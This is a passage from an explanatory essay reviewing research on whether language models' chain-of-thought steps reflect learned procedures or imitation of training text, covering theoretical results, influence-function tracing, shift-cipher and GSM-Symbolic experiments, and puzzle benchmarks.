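These models had never seen an example of reasoning, since their training samples were lists in random order. When they wrote intermediate variables, they were continuing a list as they had in training, and useful variables came up because related variables tended to appear in the same sample. Each line was therefore imitation in a fairly plain sense, but the final estimate was correct for a pair the model had never seen together. The experiment is far from ordinary language, though. Prystawski and colleagues point out that people often reason with abstract principles, while their models could only fill in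 the values of particular variables.

### Short transitions that combine into long chains

Real solutions can take hundreds of steps, and no corpus contains more than a tiny fraction of the possible solutions. In *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) described how a model can still learn to write them if each token depends only on the few tokens just before it. The model then has to learn only the transitions from one short context to the next.

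Suppose a solution has 20 stages with three possible lines at each stage, and any line can follow any line from the stage before. There are 3<sup>20</sup>, or about 3.5 billion, possible solutions, but only 19 × 9 = 171 transitions between lines. A model that has learned all 171 transitions can write any of the solutions.

Nadgir and colleagues prove that a training set doesn't need many examples to include most of these transitions. They count a solution as covered once every transition in it has appeared somewhere in the training samples. If there are *E* transitions and we draw samples at random from all the solutions, the expected number of samples needed to cover all but a fraction ε of the solutions is at most *E*/ε. In the example, about 3,400 samples are enough to cover 95% of the 3.5 billion solutions. So few are enough because few solutions use the transitions that the samples are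 likely to miss.

The model can also put together solutions much longer than its training examples. Nadgir and colleagues represent the short contexts as points in a graph and the transitions as arrows, so a chain of thought is a path through the graph. For one kind of graph they analyse, with 50 symbols and contexts of two tokens, paths of length five or less together contain every arrow, while the longest path has length at least 94.

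Transformers trained on random graphs of this kind behaved much as the theory predicts. They needed a number of samples roughly proportional to the number of transitions. In the most extreme case, a model had seen about one in 100 billion of the possible paths. It still gave more than 95% of the possible paths at least a tenth of the probability each would have if all were equally likely. The models also gave some probability to paths much longer than any they had seen.

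However, the transitions had to be visible in the text. In one experiment, the researchers relabelled the symbols differently in each part of a sequence but kept the underlying structure the same. The models then needed many more samples, as if they were learning each relabelled transition separately. They seem to have learned which tokens follow which without finding that simpler structure.

To test the idea on algebra, Nadgir and colleagues fine-tuned a small Alibaba model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on 50,000 solved equations, such as −4(2*x* + 13) + 10 = −122. Some solutions listed only the operations, such as "subtract 10 from both sides". Others also gave the equation after each operation, such as −4(2*x* + 13) = −132 after subtracting 10.

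| What the model wrote before its answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.4% |
| Operations only | 58.7% |
| Each operation and the resulting equation | 97.3% |

The current equation contains everything the model needs to choose the next operation, so the model can ignore earlier steps. When the researchers swapped in an equation from a different problem, the model that wrote an equation after every operation tended to solve the new one. But its accuracy fell significantly on problems with more than 12 operations, the maximum in its training data. So in algebra, learning the transitions didn't let the model extend its solutions as freely as the theory of graphs might suggest.

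The benefit depended on what the model wrote, not just how much. In another task, models answered questions about stories in which people move objects while others are out of the room. A model that restated each event and then wrote down where everything was and what each person believed got 86.6% right. A model that described only the change at each event got 43.8%, although its chains were not much shorter. A model that wrote out only the few relevant sentences, in about 38 tokens, got 69.4%.

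Larger models also seem to rely mostly on recent text when they reason. Nadgir and colleagues let Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B see only the question and the tokens they had written most recently. On the school problems of GSM8K, the 14-billion-parameter model kept three quarters of its usual accuracy when it could see its last 70 tokens, although its correct solutions were usually around a thousand tokens long. On MATH-500, a harder mathematics benchmark, it needed its last 400 tokens to keep that share, and its solutions ran to about 4,000. When it saw an equally large random selection of earlier tokens instead, its accuracy fell to almost nothing on both benchmarks. These results mean that most of the models' steps depend on little besides the question and the steps just before, though they don't establish how the models learned to reason.

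### What written steps let a fixed network compute

Steps can also help a model with unlimited training data, because a transformer can do only a limited amount of computation before each token. Nye and colleagues suspected this when they introduced the scratchpad, and theorists have since made the idea precise.

Given five cups in a row and a list of instructions that each rearrange them, a person would find the final order by carrying out the instructions one after another. A transformer instead processes the whole list in parallel, through a fixed number of layers. That is enough for some tasks, such as finding out whether a list of ones and zeros contains an odd number of ones, because the network can add them all up at once. But theorists widely believe that no fixed number of layers is enough to work out the final order of the cups for instruction lists of every length.

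If the model writes down the order of the cups after each instruction, the problem becomes easy, because each step only requires applying one instruction to the last order it wrote. The written tokens hold the intermediate result, unlike the meaningless filler tokens that some researchers have tried.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much a transformer gains from different numbers of intermediate tokens. For an input of length *n*, the results are as follows.

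| Intermediate tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that very shallow parallel circuits can solve |
| About log *n* | Slightly more at most |
| About *n* | Any problem for a machine with a fixed, finite memory that reads the input once, such as the cups |
| Any polynomial in *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³ | Exactly the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time |

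The lower rows rest on a proof that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, with one intermediate token for each step of the machine. Writing CoT(*t*(*n*)) for the problems a transformer can solve with *t*(*n*) intermediate tokens, Merrill and Sabharwal show that

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathsf{TIME}}(t(n)^2+n^2)$$

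TIME(*t*(*n*)) stands for the problems a Turing machine can solve in about *t*(*n*) steps, and the tilde means that the bound ignores logarithmic factors.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, proved a similar result for arithmetic expressions and systems of linear equations, with numbers that wrap around as on a clock. Under a standard conjecture about parallel circuits, no transformer of fixed depth can give the answers directly unless its size grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the problem. A transformer that writes out steps like those a person would write can solve the arithmetic with five layers and the equations with four. They explain that each written token goes back into the network as input, so the effective depth of the computation grows with the length of the chain.

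In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove that a transformer that writes *T* steps can compute anything a circuit of *T* simple logic gates can, even if the transformer's internal numbers have only a fixed number of digits. In effect, the transformer can write the output of one gate at a time and look up earlier outputs when it needs them.

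These theorems prove that suitable parameters exist, but training might never find them. Merrill and Sabharwal assume a small change to the standard architecture and an idealised form of attention, the operation a transformer uses to draw on earlier tokens. Feng and colleagues construct their networks by hand, with parameters that depend on the length of the longest problem the network must handle. A model trained on web text could satisfy every assumption and still write steps that only resemble a solution.

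Experiments by Feng and colleagues suggest that training can find such parameters under favourable conditions. They trained small transformers on a million examples each of arithmetic, equations and two other tasks. Models with three layers that learned from worked solutions were nearly perfectly accurate, even when a solution ran to about 500 tokens. Models that had to answer directly mostly got less than 60% right, even with more layers. A model trained on expressions with up to 15 operators also did well on expressions with 16 to 18. Li, Liu and colleagues trained transformers to compose rearrangements like those of the cups. Shallow networks could do this with written steps, but networks without them needed many layers or failed.

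Unlike a web corpus, the training data in both sets of experiments repeatedly demonstrated the method in a single format. Still, the results show that steps copied from text can contribute to an answer. The network gets the final order of the cups right if it applies each instruction correctly, no matter where it learned to write down the order after each one.

### Tracing solutions back to training documents

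One could test whether a model's steps come from a stored solution by removing a document from the corpus, training the model again and checking whether its answer became less probable. Doing this for millions of documents would take too much computation. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the result without retraining.

The idea is to ask what would happen if one document counted slightly more in training. The parameters would shift a little, and this would change the probability of the model's answer. If *f*(θ) is the logarithm of that probability, and ℒ(*d*, θ) is the model's loss on document *d*, the estimated influence of the document is

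$$\mathcal{I}(d) = -\nabla f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla \mathcal{L}(d,\theta)$$

The last term describes how the document would change each parameter. *H* describes how strongly the rest of the training data limits that change, and the first term converts the resulting shift into a change in the answer's probability. A positive score means the document made the answer more probable. For a model with 7 billion parameters, *H* is a table with about 5 × 10<sup>19</sup> entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

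Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used this method on two models from Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They asked each model 40 factual questions, such as the height of the world's tallest mountain, and 40 reasoning questions that it had to answer in steps. The reasoning questions covered simple kinds of mathematics that the model usually got right. Both models calculated the slope of a line between two points. The smaller one also did two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, and the larger one solved linear equations. For each question, the researchers ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on the whole response, including the steps.

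They then searched the 500 most influential documents for each question, which are the top 0.01%, for the answer.

| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 0.01% | Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

Ruis and colleagues counted a reasoning answer as present even if its steps were in separate documents, for example 7 − 4 = 3 in one and 3 × 7 = 21 in another. The few matches for the smaller model were all split across documents in this way. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers also found answers to individual steps in documents that had not ranked in the top 500, so the answers weren't simply missing from the sample.

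The documents that did rank highly often demonstrated a method. One was a JavaScript function that calculates a slope as the difference in *y* divided by the difference in *x*. Documents that gave this method in code or mathematics ranked in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger one. Pages from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites popular with programmers, were about ten times as common among the most influential documents as in the corpus.

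A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, even though the numbers were different. Ruis and colleagues found such correlations in three of the four combinations of model and task, but not for most factual questions. To check whether similar wording was responsible, they repeated the analysis with questions that looked like the reasoning questions but required no reasoning, and the correlation mostly disappeared. Some of the correlation between reasoning questions seemed to reflect how the models laid out their steps. Individual documents also usually had less influence on reasoning than on factual answers, relative to the amount of information in the response.

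### How far the tracing can be trusted

All the reasoning questions were short and mathematical, so the results may not carry over to a legal argument or a long proof. The 5 million documents were also only a sample of the corpus, so the models might have relied on rare documents outside the sample that contained the solutions. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely because subtraction and multiplication of small numbers are so common and the influential documents in the sample were clearly relevant.

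The estimates are approximate. They ignore fine-tuning, although the models had been fine-tuned before they answered, and they leave out the parameters that control attention. They also predict changes in the probability of a response rather than whether it is correct. The researchers tested the effect on accuracy separately by removing influential documents from the fine-tuning data of a 7-billion-parameter model and retraining it. Its accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

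The absence of answers from the top documents is weaker evidence against recall than it appears, because a model can recall a fact even when the passages that state it rank low for influence. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) traced facts in an 8-billion-parameter model through its entire corpus of 160 billion tokens. The documents with the most influence on a fact often did not state it. Many instead made certain names or types of answer more likely in general. A keyword search was better at finding passages that contained the fact.

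This matters especially for steps such as 7 − 4 = 3, which thousands of documents probably contain. A model could have memorised that result even if no single document influenced it much. Recalling the result would not count against reasoning, just as recalling 6 × 7 doesn't when a person does long multiplication. The correlations between questions are better evidence that the models had learned a method, because those correlations don't depend on where the answers appear.

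*Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) later applied influence functions to fine-tuning examples and found that difficult problems in both mathematics and code had the most influence on mathematical reasoning. The influence of code fits what Ruis and colleagues found in pretraining, since programs usually make a method explicit.

In *Procedural Pretraining (2026)*, researchers trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters first on abstract data generated by short programs, then on ordinary text. The models learned faster and did better on language, code and informal mathematics. The abstract data contained no human reasoning to copy, so whatever carried over from it can't have been the wording of people's solutions. *Mechanistic Data Attribution (2026)* traces individual components inside a model to the training samples that formed them. It tests these links by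 removing or adding the samples during pretraining, which is closer to the ideal experiment than an influence score alone.

Attribution can also give evidence of recall, particularly when a model makes mistakes. In *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied OLMo 2, an open model with a searchable training corpus. For each token in a chain of thought, they took the model's 20 most probable candidates and checked whether those it gave higher probability also appeared more often with the surrounding text in the corpus. They checked this separately for the words just before the token, the earlier steps and the question.

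In one example, the model had to count how often the fruit "pitanga" appeared in a list. The correct answer was six, but the model wrote "appearing 5 times", and the phrase "appearing 5" is common in the corpus. Across the tasks tested, the words just before a wrong token were the strongest source of association in up to 67% of cases. The method picks whichever source scores highest, and a correlation with frequency in the corpus can't prove that the frequency caused the mistake, so this figure doesn't mean that memorisation caused 67% of the errors. Still, a familiar phrase can evidently lead a model into error even when it has learned a method, much as it can a person.

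Ruis and colleagues accept that models sometimes retrieve solutions, especially ones that appear often in the corpus. But their results on simple mathematics are better explained by a model applying something it learned from many documents than by a model repeating a stored string. The results don't establish whether the model learned a general procedure or only a template. Every slope question has the same form, so the same documents could help a model with either. To tell which it learned, researchers need problems that the template doesn't fit.

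## Whether accuracy falls as problems depart from the training text

A model that has learned only templates should do worse on problems that look less like its training text, even when the same method solves them. Researchers have found drops of this kind with ciphers, school mathematics, letter puzzles and games. These drops are the best behavioural evidence for premise 4, that a chain of thought only reproduces patterns from human text. Most of the tests used models from 2023 and 2024, which are now far behind the best, so the failure rates are weak evidence about current systems. Which problems the models failed, and how they failed them, is more informative.

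### A cipher whose rule never changes

In a shift cipher, the sender replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. The receiver counts back by the same number, going from A round to Z if necessary. If we number the letters from 0 to 25, a letter *y* in a message with shift *k* stands for the letter

$$(y-k) \bmod 26$$

People on internet forums often hide spoilers with rot-13, which shifts each letter by 13 places. In the message "fgnl", F is letter 5, counting from A as 0, and 5 − 13 = −8, which wraps round to 18, or S. In the same way, G gives T, N gives A and L gives Y, so the message is "stay". If the last letter were M instead of L, the message would be "staz", and the rule would be no harder to apply.

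In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that language models would do worse at decoding improbable messages, because their training rewards them for producing probable text. They asked GPT-4 to decode sentences in rot-13. Some were ordinary sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" Others were made of unlikely words in a scrambled order, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4 got 51% of the ordinary sentences right and 13% of the scrambled ones. Its mistakes often replaced an unlikely word with a likelier one, as when it decoded the name "Annathon" as "Annabeth".

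Bayes' rule explains why this might happen:

$$P(\text{message}\mid\text{cipher}) \propto P(\text{cipher}\mid\text{message})\,P(\text{message})$$

The first factor on the right measures how well a possible message fits the cipher text, and the other measures how common that message is. Only one message fits exactly, so a perfect decoder can ignore how common it is. But suppose that, from the cipher text alone, a model gives a 90% probability that the last letter of "fgnm" stands for Z and a 10% probability that it stands for Y. If "stay" is 1,000 times as common as "staz", the odds in favour of "stay" are 0.1 × 1,000 to 0.9 × 1, or about 111 to 1. The model would almost always write "stay" instead of the correct "staz", even though Z was the more probable letter from the cipher text alone. McCoy and colleagues claim that a system trained to predict text should behave as if it made this calculation,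 but not that models actually carry it out.

GPT-4 also did much better on common shift ciphers than on rare ones. In a large sample of web text, the most common shifts were 1, 3 and 13. GPT-4 decoded 82% of ordinary sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. McCoy and colleagues found similar gaps between common and rare versions of other tasks.

| Common version | GPT-4 | Rare version | GPT-4 |
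|---|---|---|---|
| Join the first letters of some words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort them in reverse | 32% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |

Many web pages contain worked examples of multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32, because this converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. As a check, the researchers also had GPT-4 sort numbers in ascending and descending order, two tasks that web pages mention about equally often. It got 82% right in ascending order and 80% in descending order.

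This is strong evidence that GPT-4 wasn't applying general rules when it answered these questions. However, McCoy and colleagues mostly asked for answers without written steps, because they wanted to compare tasks, not to measure the model's best performance. To assess premise 4, we need to know what happens when a model writes a chain of thought.

### What goes wrong in the steps

Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, gave GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 405B a worked example and had them decode single words one letter at a time. The words ranged from common ones such as "mariner" to strings such as "xcbrouw", and the researchers tried all 25 shifts. They expected different ways of solving the task to produce different patterns of accuracy:

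- A system that applied the rule exactly would always be right.
- A system that applied the rule but sometimes slipped would do worse when it had to count more places.
- A system that relied on memorised examples would do best with the shifts that are common on the web, especially 13.
- A system that favoured probable answers would do better on real words than on nonsense.

GPT-4's results showed every pattern except that of exact reasoning. Without writing out steps, it got nothing right at most shifts, and with steps it averaged 32%. Its accuracy fell as the shift rose from 1 to 12, then recovered at the largest shifts. The recovery makes sense if the model can count in either direction, since going back 25 places is the same as going forward one. It sometimes seemed to confuse the two directions. With a shift of 20, for instance, it often went back 6 places instead of forward 6.

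A model that had only memorised the common ciphers would not show this pattern. But memory clearly helped too, because accuracy jumped at a shift of 13, the most common shift on the web, even though 13 takes the most steps when counting can go in either direction. At that shift, GPT-4 got 70% of the most probable words right and 26% of the least probable.

GPT-4 was almost perfect when the researchers gave it an equivalent task with numbers in place of letters. It could therefore do the arithmetic, but was unreliable when it had to count through the alphabet.

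They also compared the letters in GPT-4's steps with its final answers. The table, calculated from their counts, gives the number correct out of 100 words.

| Shift and type of word | All letters in the steps correct | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| 4, probable words | 26 | 53 |
| 4, improbable strings | 21 | 8 |
| 13, probable words | 16 | 70 |
| 13, improbable strings | 16 | 26 |

GPT-4's steps were about as accurate for nonsense strings as for real words. Nearly all of the difference in final accuracy arose when it put the letters together. If its steps wrongly spelled "staz" when the answer was "stay", it could still write "stay". But if the answer was "staz", it might replace the correct spelling with a wrong one. With a shift of 4, GPT-4 made this kind of mistake on 14 of the 21 nonsense strings that it had decoded correctly in its steps.

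With a shift of 13, GPT-4 corrected faulty steps more often, even for some nonsense strings. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that it had also memorised how to decode rot-13 text directly, and could do so when the steps went wrong. They conclude that its performance reflects "both memorization and a probabilistic version of genuine reasoning".

This is one task, but the result matters for the argument from compression to imitation. The steps show that GPT-4 had a method for decoding words, though a poor one, and applied it about equally well to familiar and unfamiliar words. Someone who saw only the final answers might conclude that it could decode familiar words but had no method for unfamiliar ones.

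### The cipher after training for reasoning

OpenAI trained o1 to do more than predict text. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested a preview version on the same tasks. The preview did much better than earlier models but still did worse when the right answer was improbable. On the shift cipher, its accuracy was 92% for the most probable sentences and 47% for the least probable.

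The accuracy gap between common and rare tasks had nearly disappeared. The preview got 100% right when joining the first letters of words and 99.9% when joining the second letters, the task on which GPT-4 had scored 3%. It used far more tokens for the second letters, though. When the researchers made some of the tasks harder, gaps returned. For instance, the preview sorted lists of words that all began with "i" more accurately in alphabetical order than in reverse. OpenAI hid o1's chains of thought, so the researchers could not check whether its mistakes arose in the steps, as Prabhakar and colleagues had done with GPT-4.

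In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, Musawi and Lu (2025) tested GPT-4o and other models on the cipher again, using 25 texts of each type. When GPT-4o decoded text, it listed the letters one by one without being told to.

| Text | Shift of 3 | Shift of 6 | Shift of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English words | 100% | 80% | 68% |
| Nonsense words | 28% | 40% | 32% |

Musawi and Lu attribute the perfect score to contamination. Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and GPT-4o may have memorised what common words look like in it. The results for nonsense suggest that contamination is only part of the explanation. GPT-4o decoded roughly a third of the nonsense texts whatever the shift, although it can't have seen them before. A general but error-prone method would explain that third, and familiarity with English words would explain the rest of the perfect score. GPT-4o also wrote a correct decoding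 program every time, so it could state the rule.

Musawi and Lu briefly tried DeepSeek-R1 in February 2025. It decoded a nonsense text correctly, but failed all five times to encode "rakibo zlmqwe" with a shift of 3, which gives "udnler coptzh". Four of its answers swapped two neighbouring letters, and the fifth had one wrong letter. R1's intermediate steps were sometimes correct even when its answer was wrong, so these mistakes look more like copying errors than an inability to apply the cipher. One text is too small a sample to show how often this happens.

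Both R1 and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, often treated their decoded nonsense as a possible mistake because it wasn't English. QwQ-32B frequently kept checking until it ran out of tokens. Treating nonsense as a sign of error was reasonable, since encrypted messages usually mean something. It misled the models only because the researchers had chosen meaningless messages.

### Familiar questions with new details

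Researchers have also altered more ordinary problems than ciphers. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues kept the method the same but changed a convention. One of their tasks was addition in base 9, where the digits stop at 8. To add 27 and 62, one adds 7 and 2 to get nine, writes 0 and carries 1. Then 2 + 6 + 1 makes nine again, so the answer is 100 instead of 89. Models including GPT-4 did consistently worse with unfamiliar conventions than with the usual ones, though often much better than chance. McCoy and colleagues regard this as another case of models doing better on common tasks.

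In the best-known test of this kind, *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers. They also made harder versions with two extra clauses, and another set with a remark that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. All the models wrote out their steps.

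| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that models try to replicate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically. Changing only the names in the questions affected accuracy less than changing the numbers. Most models did better on the original questions than on the typical rewritten set, which could mean that some of the originals were in their training data.

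These drops may be too small to support that conclusion. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, argue that Mirzadeh and colleagues used the wrong statistical test. The original score comes from only 100 questions, so a score of 87% has a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points, which is a large fraction of most of the drops. Mirzadeh and colleagues defend their assumptions, but acknowledge that the results would not be statistically significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions.

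The extra clauses had a much larger effect on the smaller models. In one question, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 after that. The hardest version adds a third price after 25 minutes and a discount on bills over $10. Anyone who makes occasional mistakes is more likely to get a longer problem wrong, so a drop in accuracy doesn't by itself show that a model is matching templates. Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that accuracy fell faster than the number of steps grew, though they note that one extra clause can require more than one extra step. o1-preview did as well on the hardest versions of the questions as on the ordinary ones.

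The paper's strongest evidence comes from adding irrelevant remarks to the questions. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. They seem to have done so because every number in a school problem usually calls for an operation. Some models still made such mistakes when given eight worked versions of the same question without the remark.

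A child might make this mistake too, for the same reason. Mirzadeh and colleagues say one wouldn't expect a change of names to confuse a pupil who understood the mathematics, but they didn't compare the models with pupils. The mistake shows that the models were relying on a habit of reading word problems, but not that they had no method of calculation, since they worked out both 88 − 5 and 44 + 58 + 83 correctly. The better models in the table also made this mistake less often. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* points out that commentators still often refer to Mirzadeh and colleagues' paper, which tested no model released after 2024.

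### Small models with a known training set

Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what GPT-4 was trained on, so researchers have to guess which problems are unfamiliar to it. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026, first released in 2025) avoid this problem in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* by training models from scratch on data they generate themselves, using a system they call DataAlchemy.

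The software engineer Sean Goedecke gives a simplified example of the task. Suppose the symbol M1 means replacing each letter with the next one in the alphabet. Given A B C D and two M1 symbols, the model first writes B C D E with one M1 left, then the answer, C D E F. The training data contain several such operations, each with its intermediate steps. A program can check every line of the model's output and identify exactly how each test differs from the training data.

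Zhao and colleagues changed the test problems in three ways.

| What changed | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Two known operations in a combination absent from training | The model often wrote out a similar combination that it had seen |
| Length | A few more operations than in training | Accuracy dropped noticeably |
| Format | A meaningless extra token in the problem | The model made many more mistakes |

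In the 2025 version, the first change took a model from always right on familiar combinations to almost always wrong on new ones. A little fine-tuning on the new problems quickly fixed each failure, but only for the change the model was fine-tuned on. Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution.

In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke objects that the main model had only about 600,000 parameters. He thinks such a small network might learn to apply sequences of operations without being able to break them into parts, and he doubts that the results would carry over to a model with a billion parameters or more. The July 2026 version still bases its conclusion on models trained from scratch in an artificial setting, so it remains open to this objection.

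Goedecke doesn't show that size is the reason for the failures, and other experiments with small models suggest that the training data matter at least as much. Once their training examples covered most of the transitions, Nadgir and colleagues' small transformers wrote paths that were not in those examples, and Feng and colleagues' transformers solved expressions slightly longer than any in their training data. A network trained on only a few fixed combinations of operations can reduce its loss by learning each combination whole. Learning the separate operations helps more when they appear in many different combinations, as they do in web text. The mirage experiments therefore show that training on written steps can produce a template, but not that it always does.

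Goedecke also argues that the letter task is computation, not reasoning, because the model never has to choose between approaches or notice that it has gone wrong. This objection is weaker, because by that standard a pupil doing long multiplication isn't reasoning either, and a model that couldn't combine two simple rules would hardly reason better on harder problems. Finally, he objects that Zhao and colleagues compare models with an ideal reasoner instead of with people, who also rely on familiar templates and often reason badly outside their own field.

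### Puzzles that get longer

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on four puzzles that they could enlarge without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves, so 5 discs take 31 moves and 10 discs take 1,023.

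The reasoning models did well on puzzles of moderate size, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had room for longer ones. Even when the prompt included the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, the models failed at about the same size.

Those failures are weak evidence of imitation. A model that is given the algorithm doesn't need to have learned it, so its problem must be in carrying it out. Even a small error rate per move is enough to make accuracy collapse on long problems. A solver that gets each move right 99% of the time completes 31 moves without a mistake about 73% of the time, 255 moves about 8% of the time, and 1,023 moves almost never.

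Another of their results fits premise 4 better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve the Tower of Hanoi with 5 discs, but it failed a puzzle about ferrying three pairs of people across a river, which takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that the river puzzle is rare on the web at that size. The river puzzle may also be harder in itself, because the solver must check each crossing against several constraints, while the Tower of Hanoi has a simple repeating method.

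Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the tests were partly unfair. The largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles needed longer answers than the models could write. At 10 tokens a move, 15 discs would take about 330,000 tokens, and the models had a limit of 64,000. Some of the river-crossing puzzles were impossible, because no sequence of crossings works for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, yet the researchers had marked models wrong for not solving them. Lawsen also found that models could write a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs. But such programs are common in textbooks and on the web, so a model could produce one from memory.

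These objections don't explain all the failures. The Tower of Hanoi with eight discs takes 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens, which is well within the limit, and the river puzzle with three pairs has a solution. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran both puzzles. The models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, even when allowed to solve it in stages. But when the researchers used only river puzzles that had solutions, the models solved some with more than 100 pairs, so the original collapse on large river puzzles isn't evidence about their ability to reason.

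### Three explanations for the same drop

When a model does worse on unfamiliar problems, there are at least three possible explanations.

**The model may never have learned a procedure.** It would then get familiar cases right by recalling answers or filling in templates, and have no method for unfamiliar ones. This explanation fits how Zhao and colleagues' models performed on new combinations, and how GPT-4 performed when it had to decode a shift of 2 without writing steps. It is much harder to reconcile with recent models' success on unfamiliar problems.

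**A model may make errors in a procedure that are hidden when the answer is familiar.** GPT-4's steps in the cipher were about equally accurate whether the answer was a word or nonsense, but it corrected faulty results much more often when the answer was a word. Its higher accuracy on words therefore came mainly from these corrections, though someone who checked only the final answers would attribute it to the steps.

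A model may recognise a familiar case and take a shortcut. Someone who can do long multiplication may still remember that 12 × 12 is 144. She will be faster and more accurate on that problem than on 13 × 17, but this doesn't mean she can't multiply. The jump in GPT-4's accuracy at a shift of 13 looks like this kind of shortcut.

Only the first explanation gives premise 4 enough support, because under the other two the model also has a procedure that works on new cases. A single model may fit different explanations on different tasks, or even on the same task. To tell the explanations apart, researchers have to vary a problem's familiarity independently of how much work it takes, and grade the steps separately from the answer. The cipher studies did this, but most benchmarks record only whether the final answer is right.

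People's accuracy also depends on what a problem is about, as it does in Wason's card test. They also tend to accept bad arguments with believable conclusions, such as "All flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers." The conclusion is true, but the same form of argument would prove that dogs are flowers. In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues found similar effects in people and models. Psychologists usually conclude from such mistakes that people's beliefs about an answer can interfere with their reasoning, not that people never make inferences. This also describes a model that works out "staz" and writes "stay" well.

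## Whether the written steps must be valid for the answer to be right

If a model works out its answer by following its written steps, wrong steps should usually lead to a wrong answer. Researchers have tested this by training models on wrong or irrelevant steps, and by checking whether the steps before right answers are valid. In some settings, models get the right answer after steps that have nothing to do with the problem.

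### Faulty examples and filler tokens

The first hints that a right answer doesn't require valid steps came from prompting. In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2023), Boshi Wang and colleagues gave models worked examples whose steps were wrong. For instance, a solution to the cafeteria problem might add the 20 apples used for lunch instead of subtracting them. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, report that such examples kept most of the benefit of correct ones, as long as the steps were relevant and in a sensible order.

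This is weak evidence about the steps a model writes itself. The model had already learned to subtract, so the examples could have prompted it to write out steps, and it could have written correct ones.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) went further in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* and replaced the steps with a repeated, meaningless token. Their transformers lost little accuracy on 3SUM, the task of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. A network can test many triples at the same time, so extra tokens give it room for more tests even if they contain no results. But filler tokens did not match an ordinary chain of thought, in which each step uses the result of the one before, because a dot can't record an intermediate result such as 23 − 20 = 3.

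A model also has to learn to use filler. A written solution guides what the model computes at each step, but a row of dots doesn't, so a model trained only on ordinary text won't have learned to do anything useful with them. Goyal and colleagues (2024) similarly found that a special "pause" token helped when they used it in both pretraining and fine-tuning.

### Mazes solved after searching a different maze

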